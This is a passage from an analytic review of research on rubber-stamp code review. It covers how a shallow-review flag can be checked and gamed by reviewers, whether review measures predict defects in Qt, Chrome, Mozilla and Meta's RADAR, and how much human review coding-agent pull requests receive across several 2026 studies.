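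Judging whether someone read a diff is harder than judging what a comment says, so the shop's engineers should expect to agree less often. The shop should let them answer "can't tell" and should report how often they do. The labels also need to be independent of the flag. If the engineers can see that an approval took four minutes and came without comments, they may apply the same rule as the flag, which would inflate its measured precision. They could instead read the diff without seeing the timing and judge whether it contains a problem that a careful reviewer would have raised. This would miss rubber stamps on good code.

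Another way to check a flag is to ask the reviewer a specific question, ideally on the same day, such as what the new code does if the connection drops twice. A reviewer who answers well has probably read the diff, though perhaps only after hearing the question. Companies with their own review tools can also compare the flag with how long the reviewer viewed the diff.

The most direct test of a reviewer's attention is to plant mistakes. Mukhtarov, Abdul and colleagues (2023), in *Towards better code reviews*, built a tool that lets an author add small faults, called mutations, to a pull request on GitHub and uses the reviewer's results on them to measure attention. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which developers add faults to a program to check whether its automated tests detect them. The researchers reported promising results from a trial with eight developers, but that sample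 is too small to show how the tool would perform in ordinary work.

Planted faults only partly solve the labelling problem, because careful reviewers also miss things. In Kemerer and Paulk's training data, even reviews at the recommended rate caught only a little more than half of the defects in code. If a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each planted fault, missing one is weak evidence of a rubber stamp. Missing five in a row is much stronger evidence, because a careful reviewer would do that only about 3% of the time. The author also has to remove the faults before merging, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual.

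### How reviewers could satisfy the metric

Once reviewers know what triggers the flag, they can avoid it without reading any more code. They may have good reason to, since one developer in Doğan and Tüzün's survey works at a company that considers "looks good to me" reviews in promotion decisions.

The combined flag is particularly easy to avoid because it requires several conditions at once, so a reviewer needs to change only one of them. For the 600-line diff, any of these would be enough:

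- Writing "Checked the retry logic, looks fine", which isn't a plain acknowledgement and so survives the cleaning step.
- Waiting 36 minutes before approving, which brings the review rate down to 1,000 lines per hour.
- Requesting a change to a variable name, then approving as soon as the author makes it.

A stricter flag could mark any approval that was fast or had no comments. Reviewers would then have to both wait and write something to avoid it, but it would again catch every careful reviewer who had nothing to say. Some of those reviewers would start writing unnecessary comments to avoid the flag, and authors would have to spend time answering those comments.

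Pull request data may show signs of gaming. If many approvals of 600-line diffs arrive 37 or 38 minutes after the request, reviewers are probably timing their approvals. A sudden increase in comments that mention no particular line and lead to no reply or edit is also suspicious. These patterns can reveal clumsy gaming, but a reviewer who pastes in plausible AI-generated comments may leave neither.

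Regular hand-labelling provides a better check. In the shop's original sample, the flag caught 7% of approvals, and the engineers estimated that 10% were rubber stamps. Suppose the shop then makes the flag part of its performance reviews, and six months later it catches only 2%. If a new random sample still contains 10% rubber stamps, the reviewers have learned to avoid the flag, and the 70% drop on the manager's dashboard doesn't reflect a drop in rubber-stamping. Of 700 approvals, the flag would now catch 14. If eight of those were rubber stamps, out of 70 in total, its recall would have fallen from 43% to 11%, while its precision would have stayed close to 60%.

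## Whether shallow review by these measures predicts defects

Even if no reviewer has learned to avoid it, a flag is of little use unless the approvals it catches let through more bugs than the rest. Researchers test this by comparing measures of review with the bugs later found in the code, and their results conflict. A 2014 study found more defects in lightly reviewed parts of a program, but a replication found that the review measures did almost nothing to help predict defects. At Mozilla, missed bugs were more common where reviewers had commented more.

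### What counts as a defect

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a program, so these studies need a proxy for the quality of the merged code as well as one for review depth.

| Outcome | How researchers find it | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Post-release defects | Count bug fixes in each part of a program after a release | Misses bugs nobody has reported or fixed, and doesn't show which change caused a bug |
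| Bug-inducing changes | Trace the lines a fix removed to the change that last edited them | Misses bugs caused by absent code, and blames harmless lines |
| Follow-up fixes | Look for later fixes to the same files | Misses fixes made elsewhere, and includes unrelated fixes to busy files |
| Reverts | Look for commits that undo a change | Misses bugs that someone repairs without undoing the change, and includes precautionary reverts |
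| Incidents | Use a company's records of failures in production | Misses milder bugs, and may blame the wrong change when several go live together |

The usual method for tracing bugs is an algorithm called SZZ, which assumes that the lines a fix modified are the ones that introduced the bug. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Reproducibility and Credibility in Empirical Software Engineering* (2021) points out that this isn't always true. Suppose the double-charging fix still fails for some customers because it never checks whether the first payment went through. If mara-w later adds the check without changing any existing lines, SZZ has no line to trace, and the original fix looks free of bugs. If she also tidies up a neighbouring line, SZZ traces the bug to whoever last edited that line. Pull requests make this worse because they can bundle several commits, some of them irrelevant to the bug.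 *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (2022) was the first to evaluate SZZ on such bundles.

Matching fixes by file is even cruder. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that a later fix touched at least one of the same files in 22.9% of cases. When people and a language model checked whether each fix corrected something the earlier pull request had introduced, the share fell to 4.5%.

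All of these outcomes also depend on somebody noticing the bug. For example, Gön and colleagues found no significant difference in reopened issues, but that covers only problems that a user or developer recognised as ones already reported.

### Lightly reviewed components in Qt, VTK and ITK

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, started with five open-source projects that used Gerrit. They dropped Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review. The remaining projects were Qt, an application framework; VTK, a graphics toolkit; and ITK, a toolkit for medical image analysis.

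The study compares components, meaning directories of code, instead of individual changes. For each component, the researchers counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release, and fitted a linear regression:

defects = β₀ + β₁ × review measure + β₂ × size + β₃ × earlier defects + …

Here β₁ estimates how defects vary with the review measure among components with similar values for the controls, which included complexity, how much the code had changed, how scattered the changes were, and how many people had written them. The researchers took logarithms of the counts to limit the influence of extreme values, dropped one of each pair of closely correlated variables, and discarded variables that didn't significantly improve the model.

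The study first tested review coverage. It then tested three measures of participation, using only components in which every change had a review. VTK had just eight such components, too few to analyse. "Yes" in the table means a statistically significant link with defects in the expected direction.

| Measure (share of a component's changes) | Qt 5.0.0 | Qt 5.1.0 | VTK 5.10.0 | ITK 4.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
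| Coverage: linked to a review | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-approval: approved only by the author | Yes | No | Not tested | No |
| Hasty review: approved faster than 200 lines per hour | No | Yes | Not tested | No |
| No discussion: approved without a comment from another team member | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

Of these measures, missing discussion predicted defects most consistently. It is close to silent approval, and the researchers ignored comments from automated tools when measuring it. Hasty review predicted defects in only one release, perhaps because it is based on elapsed time and so misses reviewers who wait before skimming the code.

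The headline estimates of up to two and up to five additional defects per component both come from Qt 5.0.0. The estimate of two applies to components where fewer than 6% of changes were reviewed. The estimate of five applies where only their own authors had approved at least 84% of the changes, so it reflects a lack of independent review and provides little evidence about rubber-stamping. When more than 71% of changes lack discussion, the model estimates at least two defects in both Qt releases. Above 90%, it estimates at least three in Qt 5.0.0.

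These whole numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers set every other variable to its median and rounded the prediction up, so "five" means anything above four and up to five. They also report that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component should have at least one defect when coverage falls below 60%, but with this rounding, that means only that the prediction rises above zero.

In the paper's raw counts for Qt 5.0.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had a defect (222 of 1,201), compared with 23% of the others (32 of 138). The gap was much wider in Qt 5.1.0, at 11% (131 of 1,175) and 35% (56 of 162). Yet the regression found a significant link between review coverage and defects in 5.0.0 and none in 5.1.0. The regression uses the exact share of reviewed changes, so the two comparisons aren't identical, but the reversal suggests that the regression results depend heavily on the controls.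 The final coverage model for 5.1.0 kept only size and the number of minor authors (people who had each made under 5% of a component's changes).

*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to reviewer expertise. It added measures such as reviewers' experience with a component and the number of changes that none of the component's main contributors had written or approved. It also allowed for curved relationships, so that, for example, the first few undiscussed changes could matter more than later ones. The study found that coverage, participation and expertise were all significantly linked to defects.

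### The replication on Qt and Chrome

In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the extended analysis on Qt data obtained from McIntosh, then applied it to six releases of Google Chrome. In both projects, many review measures appeared important in one release and irrelevant in the next. Discussion length was among the most influential variables in both Qt releases but was insignificant in Chrome.

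They also removed all the review measures to see how much worse the models became. Adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in defects that a model explains, fell from 0.62 to 0.61 in Qt 5.0 and from 0.66 to 0.64 in Qt 5.1, and stayed at 0.58 in Chrome 40. McIntosh told them that review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than traditional measures such as size and earlier defects.

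This is strong evidence that a team can predict which components will have bugs without looking at their reviews, but weaker evidence that review makes no difference. If reviewers have neglected a component for years, some of its earlier bugs got through because of that neglect, so controlling for earlier bugs removes part of review's effect from the estimate.

Much of the instability comes from correlated variables. Busy components have more authors, reviews and earlier defects, and dropping some of these variables to avoid overlap can change how important the rest appear. The extended study dropped earlier defects from its Qt 5.0 model as redundant, but the replication kept them and found them significant.

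Krutauz and colleagues also fitted Bayesian networks, which map how all the variables depend on one another instead of treating each as a separate cause of defects. In the combined data, only earlier defects, size and minor authors were directly linked to new defects, and the review measures were linked to new defects through those variables. The researchers don't claim that the arrows in these networks show causes, and they think some should point the other way.

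Review measures did have a direct link to defects in two individual releases. In Qt 5.0, the estimated chance of a defect was 5.6% for a directory with no undiscussed changes and 42.3% for one with two or more. In Chrome 39, it was 18.3% for a directory with fewer than ten reviews and 69.8% for one with at least 36. The Chrome result more likely reflects busy directories collecting both more reviews and more bugs than reviews causing bugs. The Qt result has the same weakness, because it uses the number of undiscussed changes, whereas the 2014 study used their share.

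### More comments and more missed bugs at Mozilla

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined individual reviews, which is closer to what a rubber-stamp flag does. It used the SZZ algorithm to identify reviews that had missed a bug, and found that 54% of 28,127 reviews of changes merged at Mozilla in 2013 had done so.

That figure is probably too high. Mozilla's tracker didn't separate bugs from feature requests, so the researchers treated every change as a bug fix. A reviewer could therefore be counted as missing a bug in code that worked until someone extended it. The researchers also checked 100 commits by hand and found that 9% of the candidates SZZ returned were only changes to formatting, comments or blank lines.

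They fitted regressions to Mozilla as a whole and to three of its modules, controlling for the size of the change and other technical factors. In all four datasets, reviews missed fewer bugs when more developers had joined the discussion. But in two of them, Mozilla as a whole and Firefox, reviews missed more bugs when the reviewer had written more comments. Reviewers with long queues also missed more, and experienced reviewers missed fewer. The models with participation measures accounted for only 13% to 17% of the variation, so they are of little use for judging any single review.

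The Mozilla result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from Qt. McIntosh and colleagues compared changes that had some discussion with changes that had none, while the Mozilla models compare fewer comments with more. Defects could be more likely both when nobody comments and when a reviewer has to say a great deal. The Mozilla comments also came from the bug report, where people argue about what the problem is as well as the code that fixes it.

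### How risk can make comments look harmful

A difficult change gives reviewers more to talk about and is more likely to contain a bug. Suppose the online shop merges 800 simple changes and 200 risky ones, and a review with comments halves the chance of a defect in both groups.

| Changes | Without comments | Defects | With comments | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 700 | 28 (4%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
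| Risky | 50 | 20 (40%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| All | 750 | 48 (6.4%) | 250 | 32 (12.8%) |

Comments halve the defect rate. In the last row, changes with comments have twice the defect rate of those without because 60% of them are risky, compared with under 7% of the others.

Comparing changes of similar risk solves the problem, provided the analyst can tell which changes are risky. Size is only a partial guide, because it would place a one-line change to a payment timeout among the simple changes, even though a worried reviewer might leave five comments on it. The less of the risk the recorded variables capture, the more review comments will appear to cause defects.

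Neglect can create the opposite error. McIntosh and colleagues found that nine Qt components for serial ports had many defects and that no more than 10% of their changes had been reviewed. Much of this code came from an incubation area with lax rules, and new, experimental code might well have had more bugs even with careful review, so a regression could overstate the effect of missing review. Since both errors can occur in the same project, we can't be sure whether a measured link between shallow review and defects is too strong or too weak.

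### Few defects with no human review at Meta

Meta's RADAR system, which Adams and colleagues describe, approves some low-risk changes without waiting for a person to review them. It usually combines fixed rules, a machine-learned risk score and a review by a language model. By the time of the report it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

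By the measures in the earlier sections, these reviews are among the shallowest possible, since many of the changes had no human reviewer. Meta chose these changes because it expected them to be safe, so the result doesn't show that removing the reviewers prevented 98% of incidents.

Selecting changes by risk score can by itself produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a case in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (60 ÷ 10) and the rest at 0.44 times (40 ÷ 90), a 13.5-fold difference even if both groups got identical reviews. RADAR also has other filters. For example, each set of instructions that Meta gives its coding agent must go 60 days without an incident before RADAR will merge the resulting changes.

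Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, and reports that safety didn't suffer. But it gives revert and incident rates only for all RADAR changes together, so the total could hide a higher rate among the newly admitted ones. Meta gives more direct evidence in a footnote. Domain experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, although that is hard to judge in hindsight.

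Reviewers make the same kind of selection informally. If jonas-p reviews well, approving safe changes in seconds and spending an hour on dangerous ones, his fast approvals will have fewer defects than his slow ones.

### Studies of agent pull requests

Several studies from 2026 follow agent pull requests after the merge, but none settles whether shallow review of them leads to more defects. Most compare agents with people, or one agent with another, rather than closely reviewed changes with lightly reviewed ones.

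Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to testing whether shallow review predicts defects. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, merged agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days that human ones did. The researchers then compared agent pull requests on four signals visible at the time of the merge, and those that later needed a fix looked almost the same as those that didn't. The exception was that, within a repository, having ten times as many commits was associated with 6.1 times the odds of a fix. More commits may mean a more thorough review with several rounds of corrections, or a harder task, so this result is open to the same confounding as the Mozilla comments.

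Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts within 90 days. The two studies rank the agents very differently:

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Codex has the most fixes and the fewest reverts. The studies cover different sets of repositories, and the fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code come from only 153 and 63 pull requests. The studies also measure different outcomes. Kraishan searched for revert-style commit messages in the history of each pull request's most-changed file. Such a commit may undo somebody else's change to that file, which could help explain why even human pull requests have a revert rate of 11.5%.

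Kraishan also found review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Codex did better than Copilot when measured by reverts but worse when measured by verified fixes. We can learn little about review from either comparison because developers give the two agents different work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a company study, tests whether lenient review let more defects through. It compares AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and checks whether the author opened a bug fix in the same repository soon afterwards. Authors opened a fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests. But they also opened more pull requests for new features, which bugs shouldn't cause. The estimated difference between the rise in fixes and the rise in features was only 0.3 points and not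 statistically significant (p = 0.78).

The feature comparison is a sensible way to rule out busier authors as the explanation. But the outcome is very noisy, because authors opened a fix within a week of 45.5% of pull requests anyway, and the study had no file data to show whether a fix was related. The study describes its result as suggestive, and it doesn't compare leniently reviewed AI-labelled pull requests with strictly reviewed ones.

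Studies of other outcomes add to the disagreement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the commits that introduced them and found that agent pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain such a commit. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged agent bug fixes and concluded that being merged does not reliably indicate quality. The checker mostly found poorly structured code, which may never cause a failure.

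### What a stronger test would need

Better controls would improve the estimate, but adding every available variable can make it worse. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026), a study of automated tests, distinguishes confounders, which influence both the supposed cause and the outcome, from mediators, through which the cause affects the outcome. A study of review should control for the difficulty of a change, which is a confounder, but not for the corrections an author makes after a comment. Those corrections are a mediator, and controlling for them would hide the comment's benefit because they are how it prevents bugs.

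Comparing changes just below Meta's risk limit with those just above it could avoid most of the confounding. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but changes below the limit can qualify for automated review while those above it go to a person. If human review prevents bugs, defects should drop just above the limit. The comparison would have to include every change near the limit, even those that RADAR's other checks sent to a person, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias.

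Planted faults could test the review measures as well as individual reviewers. Several people could review the same change with the same fault in it, which holds risk constant, and each person could review several changes, which helps to separate skill from care. If fast reviewers missed the fault much more often than slow ones, speed would be a useful sign of shallow review. Comment counts should exclude comments about the planted fault. Reviewers who find the fault will normally comment on it, so those who write no comments will almost always have missed the fault, however carefully they reviewed the change.

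To test whether deeper review prevents bugs, a company could randomly assign a second reviewer to some changes, or a lighter workload to some reviewers. It would compare defects between the assigned groups, including changes where the second reviewer never looked at the code. If the extra review reduced defects, the company could check whether comments or viewing time had risen in the same group.

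Such an experiment would have to be large because defects are rare. Suppose 4.5% of changes normally need a verified fix and a second reviewer would lower that to 3.5%. The experiment would then need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The online shop's 700 approvals would be far too few, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

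## How much review agent pull requests receive

To test whether deeper review prevents bugs, a company first has to know which changes were reviewed at all. Published estimates of the share of agent pull requests that were reviewed range from under 10% to almost 90%, although they all come from the AIDev dataset. The studies differ in what they count as a review and in which repositories they include. Comparisons with human pull requests also depend on whether the person who launched an agent counts as the author of its code.

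### What counts as a review

GitHub stores inline comments, general comments and review events separately, so a study that counts only one kind misses reviewers who left only another. The next table compares five definitions of review on the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset.

| A pull request counts as reviewed if it has | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| An inline comment from anyone | 9.5% |
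| A comment from a person | 15.9% |
| A formal review | 24.2% |
| A comment from anyone | 38.6% |
| A review or comment from any account except the author's | 39.7% |

The first row covers the 3,177 pull requests whose inline comments Haider and Zimmermann analysed, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. The figures for formal reviews and for activity from other accounts come from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. The remaining two come from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, by Duma and colleagues. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 90.6% of pull requests have no review comments. This nearly matches the share implied by the first row, so that paper presumably counted only inline comments.

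Duma and colleagues call everything they counted a review, but their total of 39,122 equals the number of general comments in the detailed subset, so they seem to have left out inline comments and review events. By that definition, jonas-p's two inline comments and his approval on the double-charging fix wouldn't count. The fix would still count as reviewed by a person because mara-w wrote a general comment saying she had fixed both points, and the paper describes no step that removes pull request authors' own comments.

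The highest figure comes from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 11,048 closed agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed, and described the other 9,799 (88.7%) as human-reviewed. That share is hard to believe because only 39.7% of the whole subset drew a review or comment from any other account, including bots. The filter probably removed pull requests where only bots had commented but kept those where nobody had. This is consistent with the researchers' inspection of 364 merged pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no reviewer feedback that led to a revision and no commits by a reviewer.

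### The choice of repositories

Duma and colleagues also compared agent pull requests with human ones. AIDev's human pull requests come from only some of its repositories, and the researchers first removed 1,044 that were actually written by agents or bots. The table shows results for all repositories and for the shared ones, which had both kinds of pull request in the sample. The paper gives the mix of reviewers as a share of reviewed pull requests, but the percentages here are shares of all pull requests.

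| Who commented | Agent, all repositories | Agent, shared repositories | Human, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only software | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and software | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The comparison between agent and human pull requests in the last two columns depends on what counts as review. Agent pull requests were reviewed more often if any comment counts (71.1% against 65.5%), and about equally often if a person has to have commented (30.1% against 30.8%). Human pull requests were reviewed only by people almost three times as often as agent ones.

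Using the first column instead would change the second of these conclusions. People commented on 15.9% of agent pull requests across all repositories, about half the 30.8% for human ones, but that gap comes entirely from the choice of repositories. Subtracting the shared repositories from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which 74.4% had no comments and 10.2% had a comment from a person. The other repositories may include more projects run by a single developer with nobody to ask for a review.

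Other evidence also suggests that whether an agent pull request gets reviewed depends largely on the repository. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* modelled whether these pull requests draw any review or comment. It found that differences between repositories accounted for 78% of the variation on the model's scale, after controlling for the size of the change, the agent and other recorded attributes. An average over many repositories therefore depends heavily on how many of them routinely review agents' work.

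Comparing the two groups within the same repositories removes much of this problem, but the pull requests themselves may still differ. Duma and colleagues didn't control for size or complexity. If developers in these projects gave agents simpler tasks, equal rates of human involvement could mean that agents' work got more attention than it needed, or that people's work got less than it needed.

### Comments that steer agents

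A person who comments on an agent pull request may be giving the agent its next instruction rather than judging the code. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments into three classes with a set of text patterns, which a program applies in a fixed order:

1. If a comment combines an agent's name with a verb such as "fix", "run" or "rebase", it counts as steering. An example is "@coderabbit fix lint failure".
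2. If it instead contains a command for other automation, such as "/azp run" to start a test run, it counts as automation.
3. Everything else counts as human review.

In the shared repositories, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests but only 1.6% of those on human ones. Separating it out has a large effect on the average number of comments per pull request, which we can work out from the paper's totals:

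| Comments per pull request | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Comments by people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comments by people, without steering and automation | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agent pull requests had a third more comments in total, but people wrote 17% fewer comments on them, or 42% fewer excluding commands.

The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the program had classified 96.5% of them correctly. However, the third class is much broader than its name suggests and includes "lgtm", "done", "thanks", merge notices and reminders to rerun the tests. The researchers had first tried to separate such remarks from comments about the code, but they merged the two because their annotators disagreed so often. A comment can therefore be correctly labelled as human review without containing a judgement of the code, and a reviewer who wrote only "lgtm" counts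 the same as one who found a bug.

Excluding steering also excludes some real review, because a command to an agent can report a bug. The same comment to a colleague would count as human review, so some of the 42% gap may reflect how people address agents rather than how closely they read the code.

### Fewer merges without review

AIDev's detailed records end in mid-2025, so they can't show how projects have since changed their handling of agents' work. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, followed a different group of repositories until February 2026. They started from 16,317 public repositories that had at least ten stars and had received both agent and human pull requests between May and November 2025. They then drew a random sample of 3,000, balanced by activity and by agents' share of the work, and were able to download the full history of 2,860.

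Over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but the share fell to about 12% by February 2026. For human pull requests, it stayed at about 14%. The median time to merge an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Human pull requests went from taking about 15 times as long as agent pull requests to about three times as long, although the difference stayed at around five hours.

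The fall from 50% to 12% is in the overall rate, which gives the most weight to projects with the most pull requests. The median project reviewed almost everything it merged in every month, whether agents or people wrote the code. A minority of projects must therefore have produced most of the unreviewed merges, and a few large ones could have shifted the overall rate substantially by changing their review habits.

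A second measure suggests that the change was broader. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. But this share can also fall without any increase in review when repositories merge more agent pull requests. If each one has a 50% chance of merging unreviewed, a repository that merges one in a month has a 50% chance of reviewing none, while a repository that merges three has a 12.5% chance. Some of the drop would be due to this effect if the typical repository merged more agent pull requests each month as agents spread.

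The type of change matters too. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, these were the shares without review:

| Type of change | Merged without human review |
|---|---|
| Agent, tests | 69% |
| Agent, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 41% |
| Agent, bug fixes | 25% |
| Human, all types | 8% (features) to 14% (build and test automation) |

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which agent changes to review by how risky they seem. This is plausible, since a bad test is usually less harmful than a bad fix to a payment system. But the same pattern would appear if the projects that used agents mostly for tests also happened to review very little.

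The mix of changes could also affect the trend. If 80% of agent pull requests added tests and 20% fixed bugs, these rates would leave 60% of them unreviewed. Reversing the proportions would leave 34% unreviewed, even if no project had changed its policy. Tracking each type of change separately would show how much of the fall comes from a shift in the mix.

### The person who launched the agent

Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as having human review even if the only person in the discussion was its author. For an agent pull request, that is usually the person who launched the agent. They therefore also recorded who took part in each discussion:

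| People in the discussion | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These are averages of each project's percentages over the whole period. The 34.5% in the first row is much higher than the 12% for February 2026 because the averages give small projects as much weight as large ones and include the early months.

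Suppose mara-w asks an agent to fix the double charge, reads the code it produces, comments on it and merges it. If she is the author, nobody has independently reviewed the fix. If the agent is the author, she has. Applying each rule to the whole table gives opposite results:

| Who counts as the author | Independent review, agent | Independent review, human |
|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the agent | 4.6 + 20.8 = 25.4% | 18.7 + 29.3 = 48.0% |
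| The agent | 40.1 + 4.6 + 20.8 = 65.5% | 48.0% |

Under the first rule, agent pull requests receive independent review 23 percentage points less often than human ones, but under the second they receive it 18 points more often.

We could also count only some of the launchers' reviews as independent. If a share q of them qualify, the two groups are equal when:

25.4 + 40.1q = 48.0, so q = 22.6 ÷ 40.1 = 56%

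Agent pull requests would then have more independent review than human ones if over 56% of the people who launched the agents examined the code as a colleague would have. We can't tell from pull request data whether they did.

The right rule depends on what the review is for. Because mara-w didn't write the agent's code, she may well notice a mistake that she would have overlooked in her own. But she also chose the task and wrote the instructions, so if she forgot to tell the agent to check whether the first payment had gone through, she may not notice that the check is missing. An auditor who wants two people involved in every change should therefore treat her as the author, but a team mainly worried about agents' coding errors could reasonably give her some credit as a reviewer.

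Applying either rule requires knowing who launched the agent, which is hard when the pull request comes from a bot account. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* could identify the launcher for only 80% of agent pull requests in the repositories it compared. Almost all of the rest came from Devin, and 81% of Devin's pull requests had no identifiable launcher.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pull request from Devin's bot account that claimed to make a calendar function 85 times faster. Three minutes after Devin opened it, a maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. Nobody reported measuring the speed again. The pull request's description names the person who requested the work, apparently the first maintainer. The second maintainer's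 approval makes this an independent review under either rule, but without it, the same discussion would count as independent review under one rule and self-review under the other.

Some of the gap between 25.4% and 48.0% may also reflect who uses agents. In the repositories that *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* compared, owners or members launched 43.8% of agent pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of human ones. Owners and members can often merge without asking anyone, so their changes might have received little outside review even if written by hand.

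According to Agarwal and colleagues, most of the change in review came from more pull requests getting any review at all, rather than from more people joining the discussion. Among agent pull requests with some human review, the share of repositories where only launchers took part fell modestly over the period.

### Why studies disagree about comments

Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agent pull requests than of human ones, both in total and relative to the number of changed lines. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, also from July 2026, found more discussion of agent pull requests. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many merged human ones, and found an average of 2.24 comments on the agent pull requests and 1.54 on the human ones. It concludes that reviewers engage more actively with agents' work.

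The study that found more comments covers only Python projects with more than 100 stars, and it samples equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each repository in each period. Agarwal and colleagues include all programming languages and much smaller projects.

A few very long discussions can also raise an average. The median was one comment in both groups of the Python study, but the longest agent discussion had 90 comments and the longest human one had 29. The difference in averages amounts to about 1,600 comments (0.70 × 2,275). Twenty pull requests with 80 comments each could account for that. The paper attributes the higher average to a small number of heavily discussed agent pull requests.

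However, long discussions can't be the whole explanation. The paper also reports Cliff's delta, which compares every agent pull request with every human one. It is the share of pairs in which the agent pull request has more comments, minus the share in which it has fewer. A discussion of 90 comments therefore counts no more than any other that is longer than all the human ones. The delta was 0.137, which the paper classes as negligible, though it is clearly above zero.

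Bots could produce such a small but widespread difference. The paper doesn't describe removing their comments, and its count of contributors explicitly includes agents that join the discussion. An agent that posted a standard message on each of its pull requests would raise the whole distribution. In Duma and colleagues' data, agent pull requests also have more comments than human ones when bot comments are included (2.40 against 1.79), but fewer when only people's comments are counted (0.66 against 0.79). The larger number of comments in the Python study is therefore poor evidence that human reviewers were more engaged. Bots may not explain the entire conflict with Agarwal and colleagues, who don't specify whether their comment counts exclude bots.

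The two findings could both be true of the same pull requests. Suppose six of ten agent pull requests have no comments and the other four have six each, while four of ten human pull requests have no comments and the other six have three each. The agent pull requests average more comments (2.4 against 1.8), although more of them received none.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. This covers only changes that somebody discussed. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 49.8% of agent pull requests and 62.1% of human ones had comments. If those shares applied here, and undiscussed pull requests counted as zero rounds, agent pull requests would average about 10% fewer rounds than human ones (49.8 × 1.118 ÷ 62.1 = 0.90).

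The amount of review also depends on the mix of agents. In the Python study, pull requests from Devin, Copilot and Cursor received more comments than human ones, those from Codex received fewer, and those from Claude Code showed no clear difference. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* found an average of 1.31 human comments per pull request for Copilot and 0.05 for Codex. At those rates, a sample of 65% Codex and 35% Copilot pull requests would average 0.49 human comments, and reversing the proportions would raise the average to 0.87.

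Studying only merged pull requests can miss some of the discussion. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests but 2.8% lower odds for agent ones. A sample of merged pull requests therefore tends to leave out heavily discussed agent work, and including rejected pull requests would probably raise the average amount of discussion for agent pull requests relative to human ones.

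*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a definition that avoids several of these problems. It counts inline comments only from people other than the author, and at most 20 from each reviewer on a pull request, so one long argument can't dominate the average. A pull request counts as human-reviewed only if it was reviewed within eight weeks of being opened, so older ones aren't more likely to count just because they have had more time. The definition still depends on which account opened the pull request, so it treats people who launch Copilot differently from people who launch Codex.

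### Findings that hold up

Whether agent pull requests get more or less review than human ones depends on which kinds of comments and which reviewers are counted, and on the role of the person who launched the agent. A few narrower findings are more robust to these choices.

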